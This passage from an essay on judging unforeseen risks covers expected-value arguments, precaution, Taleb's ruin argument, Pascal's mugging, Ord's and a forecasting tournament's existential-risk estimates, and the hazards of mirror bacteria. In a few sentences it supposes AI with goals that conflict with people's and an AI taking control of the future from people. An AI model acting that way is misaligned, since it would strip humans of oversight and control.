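Steele and Stefánsson think that people can judge the unknown by more than their taste for surprises. They discuss a plan to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might favour the plan under every outcome she can describe and still reject it because of what she can't describe. For example, suppose she gives the describable outcomes a 95 per cent chance and an average value of +10, and the catch-all a 5 per cent chance and a value of −300. The total is

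(0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × −300) = −5.5

so she should refuse. If she valued the catch-all at −100, the total would be +4.5 and she should agree.

Steele and Stefánsson say she could base these figures on experience. People have often been surprised when they did something new or very complicated, and she may think that the surprises from major technologies have tended to be bad. This is better evidence than a mood, but the record is mixed, because some surprises, such as penicillin, were good.

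Steele and Stefánsson also propose a rule of consistency. If a person expects only to become aware of more possibilities, and not to become less rational, her probability now should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Suppose the policy-maker thinks that after ten years of research she is equally likely to put the chance of serious harm at 1 per cent or 9 per cent. She should put it at 5 per cent today. If she says 2 per cent, a bookmaker could offer her a set of bets that she would accept one by one but lose money on overall. People break the rule when they are sure that research will uncover more dangers but leave those dangers out of today's estimate. The rule can't be used to judge whether 5 per cent was a reasonable estimate.

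### Can anyone predict discoveries?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who reasoned that anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover in ten years would already have discovered it. A Russian roulette player who knows that the revolver has six chambers and one bullet can calculate the odds, but Deutsch argues that nobody can do that for the future of a civilisation, because it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

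Even an expert can fail to foresee a discovery they are about to make. Nobody was better placed than the mathematician Andrew Wiles to estimate his chances of repairing his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, yet on the morning of 19 September 1994 he had almost given up when he saw how to do it.

Some estimates are still useful. At even odds, a person with no idea at all would be equally happy to bet for or against a commercial fusion power station opening by 2030, but almost everyone who follows fusion research would prefer one side. People can also forecast a class of discoveries without foreseeing any one of them. A drug company can expect most of the compounds it tests in people to fail, though its chemists can't say which ones or why. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev went further and used gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of several undiscovered elements, but he had already made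 the most important discovery, the table itself.

Popper and Deutsch seem right that the content of discoveries can't be predicted, but too pessimistic about predicting their frequency. Forecasting frequency, however, requires a track record of similar cases. Drug trials have one, while experiments in conditions that never occurred in nature are few and have little in common.

### An experiment with no known hazard

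People often have to decide before they have good probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose a laboratory wants to squeeze a new material under conditions that have probably never existed in nature. Reviewers know of no way this could hurt anyone outside the building. The laboratory expects the results to do as much good as saving 80 lives.

Someone who simply maximises expected value would compare those 80 lives with the risk in the catch-all. If p is the extra chance that something nobody has thought of kills all eight billion people, the experiment is worthwhile when

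80 > p × 8,000,000,000

which means that p must be below one in 100 million. If future generations count too, the limit is much lower. The word "extra" also matters, because cancelling the experiment could have unforeseen bad effects of its own, for example by leaving people without a technology they later need.

The calculation makes the disagreement precise but does not settle it. The laboratory should go ahead if p is one in ten billion and stop if it is one in ten million, and no measurement can show which value is correct. Ord and his colleagues' proposed correction for flawed safety arguments has the same problem, since it also requires a probability of disaster from an unknown cause.

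### Precaution and its costs

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where people lack firm probabilities. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a weak form of it, agreeing that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection. Few people object to this form, but it applies only where there is a threat. The reviewers haven't found one, so the laboratory may go ahead. At most, the laboratory should take cheap general measures, such as starting with a tiny sample and checking for anything odd.

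Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners drew up in 1998, did this for activities that raise threats of harm. Some people would go further and treat novelty itself as a threat. Laboratories would then have to prove in advance that their work is safe, the same impossible demand that Donahoe made of polywater researchers.

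The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including precaution. Delaying a new drug may prevent side effects but lets people die of the disease, and closing nuclear power stations may lead to more pollution from coal. He thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others. Deutsch similarly argues that a society that avoids every unproven idea still faces unforeseen dangers from what it is already doing, and will know less when they arrive.

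Sunstein's objection defeats the rule that nobody may act without proof of safety, but it does not show that acting and waiting are equally risky. If the laboratory can run the experiment just as well in five years, a delay means losing five years of benefits, while an irreversible disaster would be far worse. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes when people can't assign probabilities to them. He would still weigh the burdens and risks of those precautions, and if nobody had identified a danger from the experiment, that would probably favour letting the laboratory proceed.

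### Ruin

Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argued in 2014 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when a loss could be final. For example, a bet with a 99 per cent chance of doubling a gambler's money and a 1 per cent chance of losing it all has an excellent expected value. But a gambler who stakes everything on that bet 500 times in a row has only a 0.7 per cent chance of having any money left (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007). The average result across many such gamblers is enormous because a few become extremely rich, but humanity is in the position of one gambler, so the average is a poor guide to its prospects.

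Taleb and his colleagues would therefore ban an activity that carries even a small risk of ruin, unless its supporters can show that it is safe. They restrict this rule to harm that could spread worldwide and could not be reversed. They applied it to genetically modified crops, which reproduce and spread, but would use ordinary risk management for a nuclear power station, whose accidents are more local.

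This is a large improvement on a general ban on novelty, and it explains why repeated small risks matter. But as Trammell and Aschenbrenner showed, repeated risks don't make ruin certain if they shrink quickly enough. A gambler whose 1 per cent risk halved each round would face a total risk below 2 per cent, and the risks to a society that keeps learning may shrink in a similar way. Refusing an experiment can also lead to ruin if its results would have helped prevent another disaster.

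Under this rule, the laboratory's decision depends on whether any effect could spread. If physicists are confident that the material will stay inert in its container, they can treat the experiment like any other industrial risk. If they can't rule out a reaction that sustains itself, they should not proceed. A new organism would be much harder to approve than a new alloy, even if reviewers knew of no specific danger from either. The rule is difficult to apply because an effect might spread in a way nobody has foreseen.

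### When the worst cases decide everything

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a similar concern with a different argument in 2009, while studying climate change, where limited data leave some chance of extreme warming. His "dismal theorem" concerns cases where the probability of a disaster falls more slowly than its harm grows, which people call a fat tail.

As a simplified example, suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10 units, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If the chances fell much faster, to 1 in 10, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion, the same losses would add 1, 0.01 and 0.000001, and the worst cases would add almost nothing to the total.

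In Weitzman's model, the fat tail comes from estimating an uncertain quantity with limited data. The harm grows without limit because he made the standard assumption that losses become ever more painful as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost any amount today for a little more security later. Weitzman did not recommend that. He showed that this amount becomes finite if the worst possible loss is finite, but then depends heavily on the size of that loss. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the infinite result holds only under special assumptions and that people do not act as if any loss were infinitely bad.

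The theorem is more useful as a warning about averages than as a rule for the laboratory. If the possible loss has no limit, even a tiny chance that the experiment leads to disaster is enough to rule it out, and an equally tiny chance that cancelling it leads to disaster is enough to rule out cancelling. If the worst loss is the death of everyone alive, the laboratory again has to compare p with one in 100 million. Weitzman was also writing about a quantity that scientists can name and measure, and the laboratory has no such quantity.

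### Pascal's mugging

If a rule multiplies probability by harm, people can exploit it by claiming an enormous harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later gave a well-known version. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward or threatens a fantastic harm. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a figure so large that even a minute probability seems to justify handing it over. Similarly, someone could say that the laboratory's experiment has a 1 in 10^20 chance of preventing 10^30 future lives. The expected loss would be ten billion lives, which makes the experiment's benefit of 80 lives look trivial. Someone else could make up an equally large harm from cancelling the experiment.

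One answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This defeats the mugger's argument, but a threshold of one in a million would also exclude every risk in the million-discovery example, even though together they come to 9.5 per cent. Another is to give a claim less credence the larger the harm it describes, so that the mugger gains nothing by raising the figure. That seems reasonable for made-up numbers, but people could misuse it to dismiss a serious warning because the danger is large.

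The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

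Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection to his principle. He replies that people should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, which excludes the stranger in the street. He adds that the objection is irrelevant to AI, his main subject, because experts give probabilities there that are far from tiny. The appeal to expertise works well when qualified people are warning about an identified danger. It helps much less with unforeseen hazards, because there are no experts on a danger that nobody has thought of.

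Price also suggests using the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that threatens the whole species. This limit would be too high for the laboratory, since a one in ten million chance of killing everyone means 800 expected deaths, ten times the expected benefit. His advice about institutions is easier to apply. The laboratory can go ahead while nobody has a specific concern, but it should employ people to look for one, and managers should not be able to overrule the people doing this work.

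## Expert estimates of unforeseen risk

A few people have estimated the risk from dangers that no one has yet identified. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a chance of about 1 in 30 that an unforeseen danger of human origin will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia. A disaster that killed half the world's people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt civilisation.

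Five years earlier, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had put the chance of such a catastrophe from "unknown consequences" at only 1 in 1,000. Michael Dickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, gives both sets of figures:

| Danger over the next century | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | 1 in 10 | Between 0 and 1 in 10 |
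| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other dangers of human origin | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 (nanotechnology only) |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | No figure |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 3 million |
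| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in a million | About 1 in 770,000 |
| Exploding star | 1 in a billion | No figure |

Ord and the earlier pair disagree by a factor of more than 30 about unforeseen dangers, but both rank them far above nuclear war. Ord and Armstrong worked at the same Oxford institute, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the dangers Ord lists are independent, his estimates combine to a total risk of about 18 per cent, close to his own overall figure of 1 in 6. Without the unforeseen dangers, the total would be about 15 per cent.

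### How Ord reached his figures

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord called the figures in his table subjective, order-of-magnitude estimates. He did not expect his book's arguments to compel readers to accept the estimates. He gave numbers because a "serious" risk could mean one in a million or something much higher, and he thought readers would want to know which he meant.

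The asteroid estimate has much more evidence behind it than the others because astronomers have surveyed the asteroids, which nobody can do with future discoveries. They believe they have found all four asteroids more than 10 kilometres across with orbits near the Earth's. They have also found about 95 per cent of the 920 or so between 1 and 10 kilometres across, and they estimate how many are missing from the rate at which new ones turn up.

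Ord's estimates also depend on how he expects people to behave. If the world carried on mostly ignoring these dangers, he would put the total risk at 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6. According to Dickens, Ord's main reason for not giving unforeseen dangers a higher probability is that he expects people to be taking more precautions by the time those dangers arrive.

Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for unforeseen dangers. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird (2020) found this range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. He was also surprised that Ord ranked unforeseen dangers so high relative to named ones, though Aird had no better figure.

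Aird lists what Ord included under "other" dangers: dystopias, nanotechnology, germs from other planets, aliens and "our most radical scientific experiments". The 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers would therefore include a collider disaster only if nobody had already described it. The figure also covers unforeseen dangers that have little to do with research, such as new forms of tyranny, so it is not an estimate of the risk from exploratory science.

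In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers because his earlier estimates were heavily rounded and none of the risks had changed much. He did not revisit unforeseen dangers.

### Do the worst dangers come last?

Dickens suspects that most people give unknown dangers too little weight, though he is no more than 50 per cent confident in his argument. He notes that in Ord's table, dangers that people have always faced, such as asteroids, have the lowest probabilities. Nuclear war and climate change, which became possible in the last century, have higher ones, and technologies that do not fully exist yet have the highest. If this pattern continues, technologies that nobody has imagined will bring even greater dangers. Other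 dangers may already be possible but unnoticed, as nuclear winter was until the 1980s.

In a thought experiment, Ord imagines scientists in 1930 listing the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the risks in his book, including nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI. This is a good reason to think that today's lists are incomplete. It is less informative about how dangerous the missing risks are, because in almost a century none of those missing from the 1930 list has caused an existential catastrophe.

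The pattern in the table also reflects Ord's opinions, not actual disasters. Dickens sometimes describes it in terms of how recently people *discovered* each danger, but this doesn't fit well. Ord told 80,000 Hours that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make craters, and worked out only in 1980 that one could cause a mass extinction. People therefore recognised this danger after building nuclear weapons, yet Ord gives it a thousandth of the probability he gives them. The pattern seems to depend on how long people have lived with each danger, since they have survived asteroids for 2,000 centuries but nuclear weapons for less than one.

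A less alarming explanation is that people may overestimate any danger they don't understand, and lower their estimates as they learn more. Dickens considers this explanation but does not find it convincing. Ord has said that an asteroid impact sounds like a very plausible way for humanity to end until one considers how long humanity has survived. New technologies have no such record that would lower estimates of their risk. Dickens replies that modern technology makes most of history a poor guide, and that the United States and the Soviet Union nearly started a nuclear war more than once.

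One commenter on Dickens's essay pointed out that the nuclear example supports both sides. Scientists discovered nuclear winter late, but people had earlier feared that nuclear war would end humanity in ways that no longer seem worrying. Many newly discovered risks later turned out to be minor, so perhaps the next ones will too. The commenter considered both observations weak evidence. Fears about polywater and about epidemics from recombinant DNA also proved groundless, but people learned this only by investigating them. A few false alarms don't make the next warning false.

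A commenter also argued that a few decades of advanced AI and biotechnology without a catastrophe would be a good reason to lower the estimates, but that nobody should lower them yet. This fits Steele and Stefánsson's rule about averaging expected future estimates, because the likely small decrease after decades without a catastrophe balances the unlikely but very large increase after one.

Another objection is that few dangers are truly unknown, because categories such as AI and engineered pandemics are so broad that they include most surprises. To test this, Dickens tried to list every way humanity could end. He gave up after about a dozen entries, which included a worldwide loss of the desire to have children. He concluded that a list detailed enough to be useful would probably be too long to write.

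The objection he finds most convincing is that AI matters more than anything unknown. A superintelligent AI might take control of the future from people, or it might protect them from almost every other danger. Either way, unforeseen dangers would matter less, unless even the AI could not foresee some of them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's table gives one person's judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years ahead.

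Clancy, who used the results in his model of faster science, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made their own forecasts on some of the 59 questions. They then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed groups, and finally after seeing other groups' work. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due in 2024 or 2030. Because answers due in 2100 would come too late for prizes, they also rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast.

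The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. "Catastrophe" here means the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

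According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would produce agreement. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's views much. Slow feedback may have been part of the reason. One participant recalled that comments on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning.

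The experts were probably not typical of their fields. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Many of the movement's members worry about extinction. About half the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. An expert on viruses has no special knowledge of nuclear strategy, so this pattern probably reflects general beliefs about how fragile the world is. Those beliefs would influence estimates of unforeseen danger even more, because there is no specific knowledge to correct them.

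Subtracting the median estimates for known causes from the median for all causes doesn't give the unforeseen risk, because the medians for separate causes don't necessarily add up to the median total. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war and engineered germs (0.01 per cent) add up to about 0.46 per cent. Their median for all causes was 1 per cent, but this doesn't mean they attributed more than half the risk to everything else. Suppose three forecasters each put the total risk at 3 per cent, but one attributes all of it to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to engineered germs. The median for each cause is then zero, while the median total is 3 per cent. Subtraction would attribute the whole 3 per cent to unforeseen causes, although none of the three forecasters attributed any risk to them.

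The organisers also wanted to know whether accurate short-term forecasters give different answers about the long term, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Short-term accuracy therefore gives no clear reason to prefer one group's extinction estimates over the other's.

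### One physicist's guesses about new discoveries

Kent, who criticised the collider assessments, has estimated the chances of particular discoveries instead of disasters. In his 2026 essay, he gives a 10 per cent chance that "post-quantum" measurements are possible. These would extract more information from a quantum system than present theory allows. He reasons partly that nobody has shown that gravity obeys quantum theory, and that such measurements are logically consistent if it doesn't.

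He gives a 4 per cent chance that these measurements are possible and would make computers much more powerful in theory, and a 1 per cent chance that they do so in the medium term. So he thinks that if the measurements are possible, there is a 40 per cent chance that they would help in theory, and that if they would help, there is a one in four chance that people can exploit them fairly soon. He gives another 1 per cent chance to a similar advance from new physical laws connected with consciousness.

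Kent thinks a discovery of this kind could transform AI for better or worse, and would rather people made it while they can still influence how AI develops. He sees no plausible reason to expect new physics that releases energy, such as the "cold fusion" some mavericks hope for, which might also make cheap radiation weapons possible. Rutherford was just as dismissive of atomic energy in 1933, but he was generalising from one method. Kent can point to subatomic physics since the 1930s and to serious theories about what lies beyond it, none of which suggests a new source of energy.

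Kent's figures are personal guesses, and he expects many readers to find them too high. But he has bet the physicist Renato Renner one case of wine against 100 that physics will go beyond standard quantum measurement by 2040. The bet favours Kent if the chance of that happening is above about 1 per cent.

### How well have experts foreseen harm?

To measure foresight properly, researchers would need predictions recorded in advance, including false alarms. They cannot estimate a success rate from famous cases such as CFCs and polywater, because these are not a representative sample.

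Ord's 2024 talk gives a few examples of how expectations changed in about five years, some having been too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Experts had thought a Covid vaccine would take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Epidemiologists had underestimated how easily diseases spread through the air. Many biosecurity specialists expected governments to overspend on preparation for a while after the pandemic and then lose interest, but Ord says even the initial burst of spending was disappointing.

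He had also focused on AI systems that learn to pursue goals by trial and error, as the leading game-playing programs did. Language models then overtook these systems, and he thought his original scenario no longer applied directly. He still expected people to build agents out of language models, and they since have. All these surprises involved dangers that specialists were already studying.

People can be right about the source of a danger without knowing how it would do harm. Ord thinks it was reasonable in the 1940s to fear that nuclear weapons could end humanity, long before scientists identified nuclear winter. That kind of foresight requires the technology's power to be obvious already, as it was with nuclear weapons but not with CFCs.

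### Why the numbers are hard to improve

Weather forecasters improve because they learn the next day whether it rained. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasts of existential risk as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Even humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to show whether the experts' 6 per cent estimate of extinction risk or the superforecasters' 1 per cent was more accurate. Someone who began with even odds between the two should then favour the superforecasters by only about 51 to 49.

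Mistakes can also go unnoticed without feedback. Kent's essay gives Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change as 1 in 100, but Ord wrote 1 in 1,000, and neither number looks obviously wrong.

The wording of a question can change risk estimates by orders of magnitude. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had thought about the subject before. That seems likely, but a commenter replied that even a thousandfold effect would matter enormously.

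Careful thought can still remove contradictions and show where people disagree, but it has not made the estimates precise enough for decisions about single experiments. Suppose scientists make a million discoveries in the next century, each equally likely to cause an unforeseen disaster that kills everyone. The risk per discovery would then be about 1 in 30 million under Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, and 1 in 1 billion under Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate of 1 in 1,000. The laboratory that wanted to squeeze a new material could accept a risk of up to 1 in 100 million, so it should cancel its experiment if Ord is right and go ahead if Pamlin and Armstrong are.

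## Mirror life, a danger recognised before it exists

People usually learn about a discovery's dangers after somebody has made it, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. These organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some of the scientists had hoped to create them, but the group asked colleagues not to do so unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

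### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but rotating one never makes it match the other. Life on Earth almost always uses just one form of each of its main building blocks. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars.

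Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. Mirror-image glucose tastes sweet but provides no calories, because the body's enzymes can't process it, according to the biologist Ting Zhu's *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025). Drugs made of mirror molecules can last longer in the body for the same reason. One of them, etelcalcetide, treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists at the National University of Singapore. Few people worry about these drugs because they can't reproduce.

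A mirror bacterium would be a complete cell with all such molecules reversed, and it could reproduce. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), evolution could not produce one from ordinary life because evolution proceeds in small steps and a cell would have to reverse all its molecules at once.

The body's first line of defence depends on receptors that recognise typical bacterial molecules. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, explains that nearly all these molecules are handed, so the receptors would probably miss the mirror versions. White blood cells would also have trouble engulfing and digesting mirror bacteria. Antibodies are more adaptable and could in principle attach to mirror bacteria. But to mount a full antibody response, the body must first cut up a microbe's proteins, using enzymes that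 would not fit mirror proteins.

Outside the body, viruses and single-celled predators such as amoebae kill huge numbers of ordinary bacteria. But they rely on molecules that fit those of their prey, so they might leave mirror bacteria alone. "Confronting risks of mirror life", published in *Science*, warned that a mirror bacterium could therefore spread like an invasive species and become a permanent source of infection for people, animals and plants.

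Most antibiotics also have a handedness, and the WHO expects only a few to work against mirror bacteria. Researchers could develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but they probably could not protect every other species at risk.

### How supporters changed their minds

For years, some biologists thought mirror life would be unusually safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life might be a self-contained system that would not affect other life. When *Wired* asked Church about mirror germs in 2010, he initially replied that they could not infect people, but he later signed the 2024 warning.

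Mirror cells once seemed likely to be safe because, if they can't interact much with ordinary life, they may be less able to attack it. The same property now causes concern because it may also protect them from attack by ordinary organisms. Midgley's team made a similar mistake when they took the inertness of CFCs as a sign of safety.

The science writer Carl Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that several teams were working towards a mirror cell by the early 2020s. The US National Science Foundation had paid for some of this work. The chemist Richard Payne and his colleagues called mirror life one of the ultimate applications of mirror proteins. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who worked towards mirror cells, told Zimmer that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool" and that success would have meant "a second tree of life".

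Kevin Esvelt, who studies the risks of biotechnology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had vaguely wondered whether mirror cells might be dangerous. As the cells became more feasible, he and others seriously investigated the question. The group that wrote the warning included immunologists, ecologists and plant pathologists as well as synthetic biologists, and most of them were sceptical at first. They published a 299-page technical report along with the article in *Science*. According to the WHO, scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades, but nobody had assessed them thoroughly before.

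Adamala gave up her goal of building a mirror cell. She told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that she could list everything that needed to happen to build one, and that she now feared irreversible ecological damage and loss of life. Scientists rarely have a motive to exaggerate the dangers of their own projects, so her change of mind is evidence that she is sincere and makes the warning more credible, but it doesn't show how an immune system would respond to a mirror cell.

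Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. That may no longer be true, or may never have been quite true. In July 2026, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote that some laboratories had said they aimed to build a living mirror cell. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes symposia in Japan where scientists discussed how to synthesise mirror life, its possible economic value and its risks.

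### Would it really be dangerous?

A mirror bacterium would find less to eat than an ordinary one, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the technical report, quoted by IFLScience, argues that mirror bacteria would grow on these as fast as ordinary bacteria do.

A population spreads when its growth exceeds its losses. As an invented example, suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond could grow by 50 per cent a day, but predators and viruses kill enough of them to keep their number steady. Mirror bacteria in the same pond find so little food that they grow by only 5 per cent a day, but they lose only 2 per cent a day. They would double in a little over three weeks and multiply a thousandfold in about eight months. If they lost 6 per cent a day instead, they would die out. Nobody has measured either rate for a mirror bacterium,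 and a small difference between them could decide the outcome.

It is also unclear whether a mirror bacterium could infect anyone. Many harmful bacteria use specialised molecules to grip or enter their host's cells, and mirror versions of those molecules would not fit. British science advisers reportedly said that the mirror structure might help a bacterium escape immunity but also make it harder for it to infect cells. This report's only source for their view is a second-hand account on the news site KZ24, *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life").

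*Microbial Primer* describes mirror bacteria as possible opportunistic pathogens, which are microbes that cause disease when the body's defences fail, and which would not need such specialised molecules to be dangerous. Children born without a working immune system, like those in the gene therapy trials, can die of microbes that cause little or no illness in other people. If mirror bacteria could escape immune defences, everyone might be similarly vulnerable to them. The comparison is imperfect, because ordinary microbes can feed on much more of what they find in the body than mirror bacteria could.

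The immune system might also respond better to mirror bacteria than predicted. The coat of the anthrax bacterium contains a mirror-image amino acid. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine made from this material that produced antibodies. The paper concludes that mammals are "not completely defenseless", though this kind of response would probably not be enough alone. Zhu adds that a bacterium contains complex sugars whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune reaction than separate mirror proteins do.

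Researchers can test how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules, but they would need an actual mirror bacterium to see how one behaves. Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of the 38 authors, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. The natural precedent argument does not help, because nobody has ever found mirror life in nature. Zhu raises the possibility that it has always existed unnoticed, which would be very reassuring.

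The individual facts behind the warning are well established, but it is much less certain that they add up to a worldwide disaster. A mirror bacterium's escape from immunity and its escape from predators would both follow from its handedness, so evidence for one is some evidence for the other. This strengthens the argument, because the steps in a long chain of reasoning don't usually support each other in this way. But the same mismatch with ordinary life would make it harder for the bacterium to feed and to infect.

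Deciding whether to make mirror bacteria is easier than settling the science, because their benefits look so small. Even a tiny chance of catastrophe is enough to reject an experiment that offers almost no benefit. The main proposed use of mirror bacteria is to produce mirror molecules, and the WHO thinks chemists could probably make enough of these without the bacteria. By contrast, the laboratory that wanted to squeeze a new material expected to do as much good as saving 80 lives.

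Not everyone accepts that the benefits are small. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticises most discussion for focusing on the dangers. But those who dispute that the benefits are small would need to name one that mirror molecules can't provide on their own, and the best-known uses are all for molecules.

### How soon could anyone make one?

In 2024 the authors thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and they usually gave a range of ten to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* adds that creating them would cost about half a billion dollars. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, by Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, still gave ten to 30 years in November 2026. The range is too wide for two years to make much difference, and it depends on whether anybody tries to create the bacteria.

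Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says that a mirror organism "lies well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group needed nearly four years to make the longest mirror protein chain reported so far. A bacterium has hundreds to thousands of different components, many of which nobody has fully described. When Zhu wrote in September 2025, nobody knew how to assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts.

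In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a step in that direction, a synthetic cell nicknamed SpudCell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times article stresses that SpudCell is neither mirror life nor truly alive, but takes it as a sign that there may be less time than scientists first thought. It also cites Amodei's argument, in his January 2026 essay, that sufficiently powerful AI could shorten that time considerably.

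Zhu and the *Science* authors disagree mainly about how much anyone should do now about mirror life. They disagree less about timing than it seems, because mirror life could be far beyond present science and still be possible in 2050.

### The response in 2025 and 2026

Scientists acted before governments did. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement at Asilomar against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Biologists had met there fifty years earlier to discuss recombinant DNA. The first international conference on mirror life took place at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. Scientists met again in Manchester in September, and the US National Academies held a workshop a few days later. The National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting in September 2026.

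Several American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

International bodies were more emphatic. In March 2026 a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, *Mirror Life*, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to agree on limits. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a worldwide moratorium. SBS's *'Existential threat'* reports that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life as one reason for moving its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of danger to humanity, to 85 seconds to midnight.

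This agreement is politically important, but it adds less scientific support than the number of organisations suggests, because most later statements draw on the 2024 technical report, which the WHO calls the first in-depth assessment. If the report is wrong about immunity, the organisations that relied on it have probably repeated the mistake.

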